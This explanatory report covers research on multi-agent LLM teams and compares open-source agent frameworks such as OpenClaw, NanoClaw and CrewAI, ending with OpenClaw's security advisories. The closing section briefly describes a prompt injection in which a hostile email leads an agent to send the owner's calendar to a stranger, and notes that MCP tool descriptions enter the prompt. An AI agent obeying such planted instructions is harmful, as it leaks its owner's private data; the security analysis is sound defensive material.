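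*Why do multi-agent LLM systems fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) lists 14 kinds of failure. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) summarises them in three categories: specification issues, misalignment between agents, and verification failures. If three agents build a website, examples might be a brief that doesn't specify who designs the database, two agents that use different names for the same field, and a final test that checks only whether the page loads. *Beyond the Leaderboard* points out that theorists of multi-agent systems described coordination problems like these long before language models. But agents now receive their roles and exchange messages in ordinary language, which leaves more room for ambiguity.

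Anthropic's second experiment gives some idea of what has changed since. Teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy browser game. Each agent again had its own virtual machine, and the team shared a forum and a code repository. Agents changed the game by opening pull requests, which are proposed edits that take effect once someone merges them into the main code. Anthropic measured code sharing, which is high when agents mostly make small contributions to files that other agents wrote, and zero when no agent edits another's files.

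| Model | Pull requests | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 agents opened 876 but closed few | Agents changed the same files, and their changes often conflicted |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 agents opened 980 but closed few | As for Sonnet 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Agents merged most of them | Agents mostly kept to their own files |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Agents merged most of them | Agents mostly kept to their own files |
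| Claude Sonnet 5 | Agents merged most of them | Relatively high |

For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of pull requests that agents merged fell steeply as the team grew from 10 agents to 80. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts, but largely by avoiding collaboration. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a fair amount of shared work.

Although newer models have become much better at combining their changes, every team's game was poor, with a baffling interface and a steep learning curve. Assigning roles such as artistic direction, or making one agent the chief executive, made little difference. The agents on these teams could not reliably tell whether the whole game was any good, a failure closest to the verification category in the 2025 catalogue.

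More capable models do not necessarily cooperate better. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models in a setting where agents lost nothing by helping and were instructed to help. A model's capability did not predict how much it cooperated.

### How good is one agent already?

If one agent already completes most of a task, extra agents have few failures left to fix, but the overhead of coordinating them stays the same. Kim and colleagues estimate that using several agents stops being worthwhile once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time.

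The threshold of about 45% comes from an equation fitted to all 260 results. In it, adding agents has a small positive effect (0.040) and a negative effect that grows with the single agent's success rate (−0.236). The two effects cancel when that rate is 0.040/0.236 = 0.17 standard deviations above average, which is about 45%.

The threshold is much less certain than it looks. It depends on the positive effect, whose 95% confidence interval runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even the sign of that effect is in doubt. The negative effect is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for similarity among results from the same benchmark. Kim and colleagues call the ceiling their most robust finding, but the term that remains significant after this correction shows only that systems do better on tasks where a single agent does well, which is true of easy tasks in general. Their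 results also include exceptions. A decentralised team improved on a 62.9% baseline on Workbench, and a centralised team fell well short of a 34.4% baseline on Terminal-Bench.

The rule did better in a direct check on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. In 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, it correctly predicted whether the best of the four teams would beat the single agent. But each combination had only 20 tasks, so the margin of error is around 20 percentage points.

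Newer tests have given mixed results. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, ran a preregistered test of the 45% rule on customer service. A model played the customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company. The team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that used the database and another that advised on company policy. Over about 7,950 conversations with six mostly small models, the team's success rate was on average 28 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The team did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the validity checks, and tied in the other. In the two combinations where the rule predicted a gain, the team's success rate was 13 and 22 points lower.

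Part of this gap comes from a flaw in the team. Its orchestrator didn't have the definitions of the database agent's tools, and when ordered to change records, the database agent followed the order exactly only about a quarter of the time. Yang and Shi built a fix but didn't rerun the full experiment. With a different simulated customer, the team also won the previously tied case by 10 points. The results are good evidence that not every team will help a weak agent, but weaker evidence about how a well-built team would do.

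In *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), GPT-5-mini improved on Terminal-Bench with each larger team, while the weaker GPT-5-nano's score barely changed. The rule predicts that weak agents have the most to gain, but it seems that an agent can also be too weak to benefit from a team.

The 45% figure is most useful as a reminder to measure one agent first. An owner should also repeat the measurement when a better model comes out, since the single-agent alternative to a team that made sense a year ago may now be much stronger.

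### How far to trust the equation

Kim and colleagues report a cross-validated R² of 0.373. R² is the share of the variation in results that an equation accounts for, from 1 for perfect predictions to 0 for an equation that does no better than always predicting the average. Cross-validation measures how well the equation predicts results that weren't used to fit it. The researchers fit the equation to four-fifths of the results, test it on the remaining fifth, and repeat until every fifth has served as the test.

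An R² of 0.373 leaves about 63% of the variation in success rates unexplained. The equation's typical prediction error is therefore about 0.79 (√0.627) times the typical difference between a success rate and the average. If that difference is 20 percentage points, the predictions will typically be wrong by about 16. The equation is some help in choosing what to test, but it is far too imprecise to replace a test.

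A simpler equation with only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so the many coordination terms in the full equation added very little to its 0.373. All six benchmarks appeared in both the fitting and the test data, so 0.373 measures performance on new combinations of familiar tasks. When Kim and colleagues held out a whole benchmark, the equation did not predict its success rates well.

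They also report that their method identified the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random choice and 54% for a method based only on the model's capability. This is consistent with the low R², because ranking five options is easier than predicting their exact scores. But this result, too, applies only to familiar benchmarks. For three newer models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash) on BrowseComp-Plus, the equation predicted that the hybrid team would do best, but a centralised or decentralised team did better in each case. The study has since appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026).

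### How alike are the agents' errors?

Owners can also use several agents as a check by giving them the same question and averaging their answers or taking a vote. The benefit depends on how often the agents are wrong on the same questions.

Suppose *N* agents estimate the same quantity. Each estimate has an error with variance *v*, and the errors of any two agents have correlation *ρ*, which makes their covariance *ρv*. The variance of the sum of the errors is the total of all the variances and covariances. There are *N* variances of *v* and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of *ρv*. Averaging divides the sum by *N*, and so divides its variance by *N*²:

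variance of the average = [*Nv* + *N*(*N* − 1)*ρv*] / *N*² = *v*[*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*N*]

Suppose each agent's error has variance *v* and the errors of any two agents have correlation *ρ*. Averaging the answers of ten agents reduces the error variance to 0.10*v* if their errors are independent (*ρ* = 0), but only to 0.55*v* if *ρ* = 0.5. Since 1/0.55 ≈ 1.8, averaging ten agents with that correlation reduces the variance only as much as averaging about 1.8 independent ones.

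If ten agents value a flat, each with a typical error of €20,000, and their errors are independent, the average of their estimates would typically be off by about €6,300. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the average would be off by about €14,800, so paying for nine extra agents would remove only about a quarter of the error.

Voting has a similar problem. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) shows that as more copies of one model vote, the result settles on the answer that the model gives most often. More votes correct occasional mistakes, but if the model usually gets a question wrong, they make the wrong answer more certain to win. In experiments with the cooperative card game Hanabi, *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found that copies of the same model were all wrong at once far more often than they would be if their errors were independent.

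Using different models for different agents has limited benefit because the models tend to make the same mistakes. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama on judging how real-world questions had turned out. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. At the average of about 0.6, three such models are equivalent to roughly 1.4 independent ones. They often failed for the same reason: the evidence they had retrieved was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading. This suggests that agents should have different sources as well as different models.

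Mixing in a weaker model can also lower a team's score. When Kim and colleagues combined models of different strengths on BrowseComp-Plus, centralised teams scored 12.6 percentage points below teams made up entirely of the stronger model, while decentralised teams scored 2 points above. Correlated errors may become a bigger problem as models improve. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites two 2025 studies which found that more capable models have more strongly correlated errors.

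An owner can measure how correlated the agents' errors are by running a few agents on tasks with known answers and recording which tasks each one gets wrong. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a more elaborate version that uses a small pilot to estimate how many agents in a larger team would add independent evidence, and whether that number keeps rising as the team grows or reaches a limit.

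### When a team beats one stronger agent

A team of agents that outperforms each of its members may still be a poor use of money, because one agent given the whole budget might do better. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) works out when a team outperforms a single agent on the same budget.

In Liu and colleagues' main model, agents answer a yes-or-no question. The agents vote in groups of *b*, the winning answers are combined in groups of *b* by another vote, and this repeats until one answer is left. The researchers measure each agent's edge over guessing, which is 0 for a coin toss, 0.2 for an agent with 60% accuracy, and 1 for an agent that is always right.

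A single agent's advantage grows in proportion to its computation budget raised to the power *β*, while a team's grows in proportion to the number of agents raised to the power *s*. The team's advantage can therefore outgrow that of one stronger agent only if *s* > *β*.

The value of *s* depends on the gain at each level of voting, *α*:

*α* = *γ*[*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)*g*], and *s* = log *α* / log *b*

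Here *ρ* is again the correlation between errors, and *γ* is the share of an agent's edge that survives when it sends its answer on. *g* is the gain from a vote among *b* independent agents that are each only slightly better than chance. For groups of five, *g* is 1.875. Suppose *β* is 0.3, so that doubling a single agent's budget raises its edge by 23%:

| Correlation *ρ* | Edge that survives each message *γ* | Gain per level *α* | *s* | Outcome |
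|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.88 | 0.39 | A team can win |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.44 | 0.23 | One stronger agent is better |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.86 | Below 0 | Each extra level makes the team worse |

The paper's title comes from the bottom row. When *α* is 1 or less, every level of voting loses more information than it adds, and a large enough team does no better than guessing. The team improves with size, up to a ceiling, when *α* is above 1.

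Even when *s* > *β*, the budget must be large enough to cover the messages, and the required budget rises sharply as *s* gets close to *β*. Liu and colleagues also prove that *s* can never exceed 1/2 in this kind of team. If one agent's edge grows at least as fast as the square root of its budget, the owner should put the whole budget into that agent.

Under the theory's narrow assumptions, agents start out barely better than chance, send only a yes or a no, and all answer the same question instead of dividing the work. Liu and colleagues tested it only in simulations that share these assumptions, and they present it as a way to find out what limits a team's performance. It doesn't conflict with the large gains on Finance-Agent, because the subagents there looked at different things. It does apply to an owner's plan to run ten copies of an agent and take the majority answer.

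### Who checks the merged result?

Splitting a task among several agents adds the work of combining their results and checking them for errors. Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, while centralised teams, whose orchestrator checks the subagents' work, amplified them by a factor of 4.4. Decentralised and hybrid teams fell in between, at 7.8 and 5.1.

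These figures are estimates, based on each run's token records, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. They don't mean that independent teams failed 17 times as often as single agents. Independent teams failed 63.0% of the time and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. For centralised teams, the ratio was about 1.0. Error amplification by itself didn't significantly predict success once the equation took other features of the teams into account.

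The comparison also puts independent teams at a disadvantage, because their final step only joined the outputs together, and even a simple vote might have caught some mistakes. Still, the error breakdown shows that an orchestrator can reduce omissions. Single agents left out facts they had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% for centralised teams. Too much structure causes other errors. Coordination failures, such as misread messages, occurred in 1.8% of cases in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones.

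An orchestrator that runs on the same model as its subagents is likely to miss the same errors they do, so where the task allows it, the best checker is something other than a model. *WybeCoder* (2026) generates code and a formal proof that the code is correct, splitting the work into subgoals for different agents. With GPT-5, giving more model calls to one such team worked better than starting a second, separate team until the total reached about 1,200 calls. For agents that worked sequentially, that point came at about 22 calls. A likely reason is that a program can check each proof, so a team can build on finished pieces without relying on the agents that produced them to be right.

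Most tasks have no proof checker, but many have something close to one, such as a test suite, a set of accounts that must balance, or a person who can quickly recognise a good answer. If a task has no such check, its owner should be wary of giving it to a team of agents, because the merged result may look finished even when parts of it are wrong.

### What does the team cost in tokens?

Kim and colleagues' averages show how much efficiency each architecture gives up:

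| Architecture | Average success rate | Average turns per task | Successes per token (single agent = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 0.63 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 0.35 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 0.32 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 0.20 |

The architectures had matching budgets for reasoning tokens, so the differences in efficiency presumably come from the tokens that agents use to write and read messages. This overhead grows quickly with team size. Kim and colleagues' fitted trend implies about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, and they conclude that with more than three or four agents, a fixed budget leaves each agent too little for its own work. In Yang and Shi's customer-service test, the team at best matched the single agent even without a budget limit, and it used 5.5 times as many tokens to do so.

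A team can still be worth the extra cost. Suppose one agent costs €1 per attempt and a centralised team costs €3.10, which is about the ratio in the table. On the finance tasks, the team's success rate was 28 percentage points higher, so the extra €2.10 per attempt pays for itself if each additional success is worth more than about €7.50.

It is fairer to compare the team, at €3.10, with three attempts by the single agent, which would cost €3. If the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 72% of the time, compared with 63% for the team. In practice they would tend to fail together, and someone would have to pick out the right answer. Repeated attempts are still hard to beat. Yang and Shi cite a 2026 study by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which automatically designed teams mostly did worse than taking the most common of five answers from one model, while costing up to ten times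 as much.

An owner with many similar tasks can decide by running a pilot that gives the single agent and the team the same total number of tokens. The pilot must be large enough to detect the difference that matters. A success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points with 20 tasks and about 10 with 100. A 100-task pilot would therefore detect a gain as large as the one on Finance-Agent, but not one as small as the 3 points on BrowseComp-Plus.

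## Choosing an open-source agent framework

Several kinds of software can run one agent or a group of them. A personal assistant such as OpenClaw is a finished program that people install and talk to. A developer library such as CrewAI provides parts that programmers use to build their own agents. AI laboratories also publish agent kits, and each kit tends to work best with that laboratory's own models. For many people, a closed product is a reasonable alternative to all of these.

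In the usual closed product, according to IBM, one company controls the model, memory, tools, interface and security so that they work together reliably. An open framework lets the owner replace any of those parts, but the owner must then make sure they still work together.

### How OpenClaw works

The centre of OpenClaw is the gateway, a program that runs continuously on the owner's computer. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, the gateway holds all the connections to messaging services, including WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Signal and iMessage. If Nadia types a request into Telegram on the train, the gateway at home receives it, runs the loop and sends the reply back through Telegram. She doesn't have to learn a new app, but her computer has to stay on. Her phone can also connect directly to the gateway and give it access to functions such as the camera or her location, once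 she approves the device.

The connection to a model is configurable. OpenClaw's providers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral, along with Ollama and LM Studio, which run models on the owner's hardware.

A model keeps nothing between calls, so OpenClaw stores memories as text files. Its *Memory overview* lists a file for the owner's preferences (USER.md), one for lasting facts and decisions (MEMORY.md) and a dated notes file for each day. The framework loads the first two at the start of a session, and the agent can search the daily notes when it needs them. A background process later copies the useful parts of those notes into MEMORY.md.

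To lose less in compaction, OpenClaw also runs an extra turn before it shortens a conversation. This turn, which the owner doesn't see, reminds the agent to save anything important. That makes Nadia's condition about Friday more likely to survive, but the model still decides what counts as important.

An agent can also start work without a message. OpenClaw's *Automation* describes jobs that run at set times, such as a report at nine each morning. It also describes a "heartbeat", a turn that runs every 30 minutes by default to check whether anything needs attention. That could mean 48 unprompted turns a day, and Nadia may be paying for the tokens, though OpenClaw skips the heartbeat when its list is empty. She can also write standing orders, which the framework adds to every session. One might authorise the agent to decline any meeting before ten.

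### What the owner gains from openness

Being able to choose the model matters most when prices or quality change. A closed assistant usually runs only its maker's models, which the maker can tune to work with its own tools. An OpenClaw owner can switch to a competitor's model and keep the same memories and skills. The owner can also run a model at home. NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* recommends a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters for a graphics card with at least 24 GB of memory, and models with 9 or 12 billion for a 12–16 GB card. Models of these sizes are much weaker than the best closed ones.

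Nadia also controls her agent's memory. She can open MEMORY.md in a text editor, correct a mistake or copy the file to another computer. Many closed assistants keep memories on the company's servers, which is more convenient if she uses several devices or her laptop breaks. Some closed products also use local files. Claude Code, Anthropic's proprietary coding agent, saves memories to the user's disk in the same plain format, and OpenClaw can import them.

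Storing files locally doesn't guarantee privacy, because the prompt still goes to the model provider. OpenClaw's memory search also uses OpenAI by default to convert notes into embeddings, the lists of numbers that let it search by meaning. To keep all her data at home, Nadia would have to set up local models to process prompts and create embeddings.

Open code lets people adapt a framework without negotiating with its maker or starting from scratch. OpenClaw's MIT licence allows anyone to copy, change and sell it, so anyone can start a fork, a separate version under different control. Chinese developers adapted OpenClaw to DeepSeek's models and Chinese messaging apps, and Tencent and Z.ai announced services based on it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February 2026, but by May the company was internally testing ClawPilot, its own desktop version.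 It has since announced Microsoft Scout, a business product that uses OpenClaw's code.

Being able to read a framework's code is less useful when there is too much of it to read. In *Andrej Karpathy talks about "Claws"*, Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who was wary of running OpenClaw but found NanoClaw appealing, a smaller rival with a core of about 4,000 lines. Most users will read neither codebase and will depend on others to find the flaws. Users of a closed product depend on the company in the same way, but fewer outsiders can check its work.

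Skills can be reused across assistants more because they share a format than because the frameworks are open. Nous Research's *Skills System* explains that Hermes Agent, another open-source assistant, can install skills from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry. Claude Code uses the same SKILL.md files, according to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*. A closed product can offer a smaller catalogue that its maker has reviewed, whereas OpenClaw advises owners to treat third-party skills as untrusted code.

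Finally, an open framework lets people without a laboratory's backing take part. Peter Steinberger wrote the first version of OpenClaw as a hobby, using models that other companies had trained. By his count, quoted in The AI Corner, more than 18,000 people reported a problem or proposed a change in the first eight months, and almost 3,000 have code in the project. A closed product is easier to start using, but its users can only ask for changes. OpenClaw has become easier to install, although one of its maintainers warned early in 2026 that it was far too dangerous for anyone who couldn't use a command line.

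### How MCP connects an agent to its tools

Shared protocols such as MCP reduce the work of connecting frameworks to services. Without a standard, connecting each of 20 frameworks to each of 50 services would take 20 × 50 = 1,000 separate connectors. With MCP, each framework implements the client side once and each service implements the server side once, for a total of 70 implementations.

Suppose Nadia's calendar company runs an MCP server:

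1. Nadia gives OpenClaw the server's address and logs in to her calendar account, which authorises the framework to use it.
2. OpenClaw asks the server which tools it offers. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the arguments it accepts.
3. OpenClaw adds these definitions to the prompt.
4. When the model calls the search tool, OpenClaw checks that Nadia's settings allow the call and sends it to the server.
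5. The server checks her authorisation, searches the calendar and returns the result, and the loop continues as usual.

Because each request has stood alone since the July 2026 version of MCP, a large service can let any of its machines answer.

MCP makes tools compatible but not trustworthy. The server's maker writes the tool descriptions in step 2, and they go into the prompt with everything else.

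Closed products can also use MCP, as Claude does, but their makers keep the power to decide which servers users may connect, while whoever runs an open framework makes that decision alone.

No single company now controls the protocols. Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025, and Google's A2A has since moved there too. Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI helped start the foundation. Member companies influence its budget through a governing board, while each protocol's maintainers make the technical decisions. The Agentic AI Foundation is separate from the OpenClaw Foundation, so if OpenClaw declined, Nadia's calendar server would still work with other frameworks.

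### Why the agent standards of the 1990s stayed small

Researchers tried to build open networks of agents long before language models existed. In the 1990s SRI International, a research institute in California, developed the Open Agent Architecture. Each agent registered its abilities with a central server. When an agent made a request, the server divided it among agents with the right abilities, much as an orchestrator does today. They all communicated in the Interagent Communication Language, a formal language that SRI designed.

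Other groups tried to standardise the messages between agents. KQML, which came out of a US defence research programme in the early 1990s, labelled each message with its purpose, such as telling or asking. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), founded in 1996, published a similar language, along with rules for how agents find one another.

SRI's architecture became a foundation for CALO, a Pentagon-funded assistant project that later led to Siri. But neither it nor FIPA's standards produced a large public network of agents, probably mainly because agents lacked a shared vocabulary. If Nadia's agent asked for a "free slot" and Owen's recorded "availability windows", a programmer had to define how the two terms matched before the agents could exchange a useful message. Every new subject needed more definitions, and too few agents were capable enough to justify the work. Meanwhile,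 companies could connect their systems more simply with ordinary web interfaces.

FIPA also defined the meaning of a message in terms of the sender's beliefs and intentions. For example, an agent informing another of something had to believe it was true. But no one could check the beliefs of an agent that belonged to someone else.

Language models have removed most of the vocabulary problem, since they can usually recognize that "free slot" and "availability window" mean the same thing. That is a good reason to expect MCP and A2A to spread further than their predecessors did, and MCP already has. But language models have not made other owners' agents honest or given companies a reason to let outside agents into their systems.

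### OpenClaw's growth and its dependence on OpenAI

Steinberger published OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Warelay. After several name changes, one forced by a trademark complaint from Anthropic, it became OpenClaw on 30 January 2026. Willison (2026) noted that by mid-February, 600 contributors had made 10,000 changes to the code and the project had 196,000 stars on GitHub. By 2 March it had 247,000 stars.

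Starring a project bookmarks it, so these numbers measure interest better than use. OpenClaw's mid-2026 announcement of its foundation reports 4.5 million new agents a week, but this figure doesn't show how many of them people kept using. Techzine's *Will OpenClaw regain relevance with the 2.0 release?* questions the project's standing and points out that the functions that made it famous are now everywhere.

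For someone choosing a framework, who controls the project matters more than its fame. iTnews' *OpenClaw founder joins OpenAI* reported that when OpenAI hired Steinberger in February, Sam Altman promised that a foundation would house OpenClaw as an open-source project with OpenAI's continued support. Steinberger wrote at the time that OpenAI already sponsored the project. The OpenClaw Foundation is now an American non-profit with a full-time staff. Its largest donor is the University of Michigan, and OpenAI is another major donor. Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, became a sponsor in September (Watt, 2026, *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation*).

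Money is therefore probably not OpenAI's main source of influence. Steinberger still makes the decisions, "especially the technical ones", according to the announcement, and OpenAI pays his salary. He also leads Claw Labs, an OpenAI team that works on improvements the two organisations share. OpenAI supplies the project with model use and Codex Security, a tool that looks for flaws in the project's code. If a contributor proposed a feature that would make it easier to switch from a ChatGPT subscription to a competitor, Steinberger would have to decide whether to accept something that could cost his employer money.

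So far there is little sign that OpenAI has used this position against its competitors. OpenClaw still connects to their models, and since version 2.0 setup has recognised an existing Claude subscription as readily as a ChatGPT one. Microsoft, NVIDIA, Tencent and Red Hat all have engineers working on the project and products or services that depend on it, so they would notice if it began to favour OpenAI. The announcement says OpenAI has committed to keeping OpenClaw open and independent, but gives no terms.

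The licence offers some protection as well, because no one can withdraw code that is already public. But a fork would take a lot of work to maintain. OpenClaw reports that version 2.0 came nearly seven weeks after the previous release and combined over 16,000 proposed changes. To keep up, a fork's maintainers would have to review more than 300 a day. Microsoft or Tencent could manage that, but a group of volunteers probably couldn't, and an individual owner would do better to move to another framework.

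OpenClaw is thus legally independent, but in practice it depends partly on Steinberger and, to a lesser extent, on one company's donations. A technical lead who doesn't work for OpenAI and has the authority to overrule Steinberger would be a better safeguard than another donor.

### Personal assistants, developer libraries and laboratory kits

NanoClaw is the clearest contrast to OpenClaw among personal assistants. After connecting OpenClaw to WhatsApp and a startup's sales data, Gavriel Cohen found that it didn't isolate agents from one another and stored personal conversations as plain text. He wrote the first version of NanoClaw as a replacement in a weekend, according to Techzine's *NanoClaw integrates with Docker to bring trust to AI agents*. NanoClaw runs every agent in a container, a sandbox with its own files and settings, on the assumption that agents will sometimes misbehave.

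TechTarget's *NanoClaw AI agents find a home in Docker Sandboxes* describes a second layer of isolation, added in March 2026. Containers on one computer share the core of its operating system, so a flaw in that core could let an agent escape its container. Docker, which makes container software, can run NanoClaw inside a small virtual machine with its own operating system. NanoClaw's simplicity came with a narrower choice of models, since at launch it was a wrapper around a reduced version of Claude Code.

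CrewAI serves a different user, a programmer who wants to build a team of agents into a product. The programmer writes Python code that gives each agent a role, a goal and a set of tools. Agents in a "crew" can delegate work to each other, while a "flow" follows steps the programmer fixed in advance. João Moura released the library in December 2023. His company, CrewAI Inc., sells a version for businesses and had raised $18 million by October 2024. Version 1.15.22 came out in September 2026, so the project is still active.

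Its competitors include LangGraph, which represents a job as a graph of steps, and Microsoft's Agent Framework, the successor to the company's AutoGen library. Docker Agent can combine models from several providers in one configuration. This makes it easy to give a checker a different model from the agent it checks, though models from different companies still make many of the same mistakes.

A library of this kind is worth learning only if a pilot has shown that a team of agents does better than a single agent, or if the programmer needs control over each step. OpenClaw can also hand work to subagents, which is enough for occasional jobs that split easily into parts.

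The AI laboratories' own kits are also for programmers. OpenAI's Agents SDK and Google's Agent Development Kit are open source and can call other companies' models, while Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK is for Claude. A laboratory can add support for a new model feature to its kit on the day the feature is released. It can also change the kit to suit its own products without giving outside users a vote.

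| Framework | Suits | Isolation | Models | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | People who want an assistant in their chat apps | A sandbox that the owner has to turn on | Many hosted and local models | A non-profit foundation, with Steinberger in charge of technical decisions |
| NanoClaw | People who want an assistant with stricter separation | A container for each agent | Claude at launch | Its founders' company, NanoCo |
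| CrewAI | Programmers building teams of agents | The programmer has to arrange it | Many hosted and local models | CrewAI Inc. |
| Laboratory kits | Programmers who mainly use one laboratory's models | Depends on the kit | The laboratory's own, sometimes others | The laboratory |

### What to check before choosing

Isolation by default deserves the most weight for an agent that reads private mail, because many owners never change the defaults. A framework without it can still be suitable, because the owner can add a separate sandbox. NVIDIA's open-source sandbox, OpenShell, can run OpenClaw, Claude Code or Codex without changes to their code, and it blocks whatever the owner hasn't allowed. NemoClaw, NVIDIA's package of OpenClaw, OpenShell and open-weights models, began in March 2026 as an early preview. NVIDIA told people not to use it in production, so a business should check whether that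 warning still applies.

A long list of supported models is of little use if the model the owner plans to use handles tools badly. It is better to test that model on ten or twenty real tasks, and then test a second one in case the first becomes too expensive or its provider changes the terms.

The useful governance questions are who can publish a release, who employs them, and who would take over if they left. Steinberger used to publish every OpenClaw release alone but now does so with an employee of the foundation. OpenClaw says each release goes through scripted checks and needs sign-off.

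Release discipline is hard to judge from the number of releases. OpenClaw published 106 in its first 230 days, or roughly one every two days, and then none for nearly seven weeks. Frequent releases deliver fixes quickly, but each one can break something, and during the long gap fixes had to wait. Updates can also remove features and data. OpenClaw 2.0, officially version 2026.8.1, dropped an experimental feature that inferred follow-up tasks from conversations and deleted the data it had stored. Owners who relied on those follow-ups would have had to recreate them as scheduled jobs. OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) added full backups, and owners should make one before every update.

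Nadia can test how easy a framework is to leave before she depends on it. Nous Research's *Openclaw Migration* describes an importer that copies an OpenClaw agent's memories, personality file, list of permitted commands and skills into Hermes Agent, then reports what it couldn't move and why. Running it after a week of use would show her how much of her setup is specific to OpenClaw. In the other direction, OpenClaw's memory importer takes only the memory files from Hermes, so she would have to move skills separately and log in to her accounts again.

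If Nadia only wants help with meetings, a closed assistant that connects to her calendar will probably work just as well for her as OpenClaw and need less upkeep. OpenClaw makes more sense if she wants to reach one agent from several chat apps, change models freely or keep her agent's memory in files she can edit. If the agent will also read confidential work documents, she should start with NanoClaw or run OpenClaw inside a separate sandbox.

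## Judging whether open development makes an agent framework safer

Peter Steinberger argues that OpenClaw became safer more quickly because anyone could inspect it. In a post on OpenClaw's website, he accepts that no software that runs tools, holds credentials and installs plugins is safe by default, but says public attention exposed bugs in logins, approvals and the sandbox, which the project then fixed. The project also moved functions from the core into plugins, which leaves less code that every owner has to trust. He adds that companies that use OpenClaw also helped make it safer.

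Critics answer that people adopted OpenClaw long before it was secure. In February 2026, Fort wrote in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* that millions of people were running it while very few were auditing it. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher quoted in Fortune (2026), doubted that fixing vulnerabilities could remove the underlying danger, which is that the agent acts on its own. Other critics object to OpenClaw's loose default settings, or point out that attackers can use open code and open models too.

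Steinberger is talking about how quickly OpenClaw improved, and Fort about how risky it was when people installed it, so both could be right. The effect of openness is also hard to separate from the effect of fame. OpenClaw's code was readable from the start, but researchers didn't examine it in large numbers until it became popular, so an obscure open framework may have no one checking it.

### What the advisory figures show

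GitHub, which hosts OpenClaw's code, recorded 1,309 security advisories for the project between 10 January and 30 April 2026, or about 12 a day. Steinberger's post gives the totals and the figures for critical reports, and the rest follow by subtraction:

| Severity claimed | Received | Published | Closed as invalid | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 109 | 14 (13%) | 95 (87%) | 0 |
| Anything lower | 1,200 | 521 (43%) | 651 (54%) | 28 (2%) |
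| All | 1,309 | 535 (41%) | 746 (57%) | 28 (2%) |

Steinberger concludes that the more alarming a report is, the more likely it is to be nonsense. Some people reported that the agent can run commands, which is its purpose. Others reported that someone who already has the owner's access token can do harm with it. Rejecting 746 such reports at half an hour each would take one maintainer more than nine 40-hour weeks. The maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source download tool, ended their bug bounty in January after a flood of similar reports.

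However, the maintainers also decide what "invalid" means. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* assumes that each gateway has a single owner or a team whose members trust one another. The maintainers take no action on a prompt injection unless it also gets past a policy, a login or the sandbox. If a hostile email tricks Nadia's agent into sending her calendar to a stranger through a mail tool she has allowed, she loses private data, but the maintainers don't count this as a vulnerability in OpenClaw.

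The definition is reasonable for deciding what to patch, since changing a few lines of the framework won't stop a model from following hostile instructions. But it means the 746 closed reports could include real dangers as well as nonsense. GitHub doesn't show closed reports to the public, so outsiders can't check the proportions. Even if the maintainers were wrong about only 5% of the 95 critical reports they closed, there would be about five critical vulnerabilities beyond the 14 they published.

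The people who file reports also have interests. A published vulnerability usually gets an entry in the CVE list, a public catalogue of security flaws, and Steinberger calls every entry against OpenClaw a career trophy. Fort, for example, co-founded AISLE, a company that sells automated code analysis, and his post ranks AISLE first among OpenClaw's reporters, with 15 of the 73 advisories published by mid-February. The maintainers accepted those 15 flaws, so this incentive can produce useful work. But a large number of advisories doesn't mean there are as many independent reviewers. flyingpenguin's *OpenClaw is Cooked* found only 21 credited accounts across all of April's advisories.

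Severity labels are unreliable too. The Hacker News' *Four OpenClaw Flaws Enable Data Theft, Privilege Escalation, and Persistence* (2026) lists the worst of the four flaws with both a score of 9.6 out of 10, which is critical (9 or above), and a score of 6.3, which is medium.

OpenClaw's maintainers acknowledged at least 535 flaws within four months, which is a lot for software that people trust with their email. They also reached a decision on 98% of the reports. Steinberger says fewer reports now arrive because the project has hardened the system. That may be true, but reporters could also have lost interest or learned which reports the maintainers reject.

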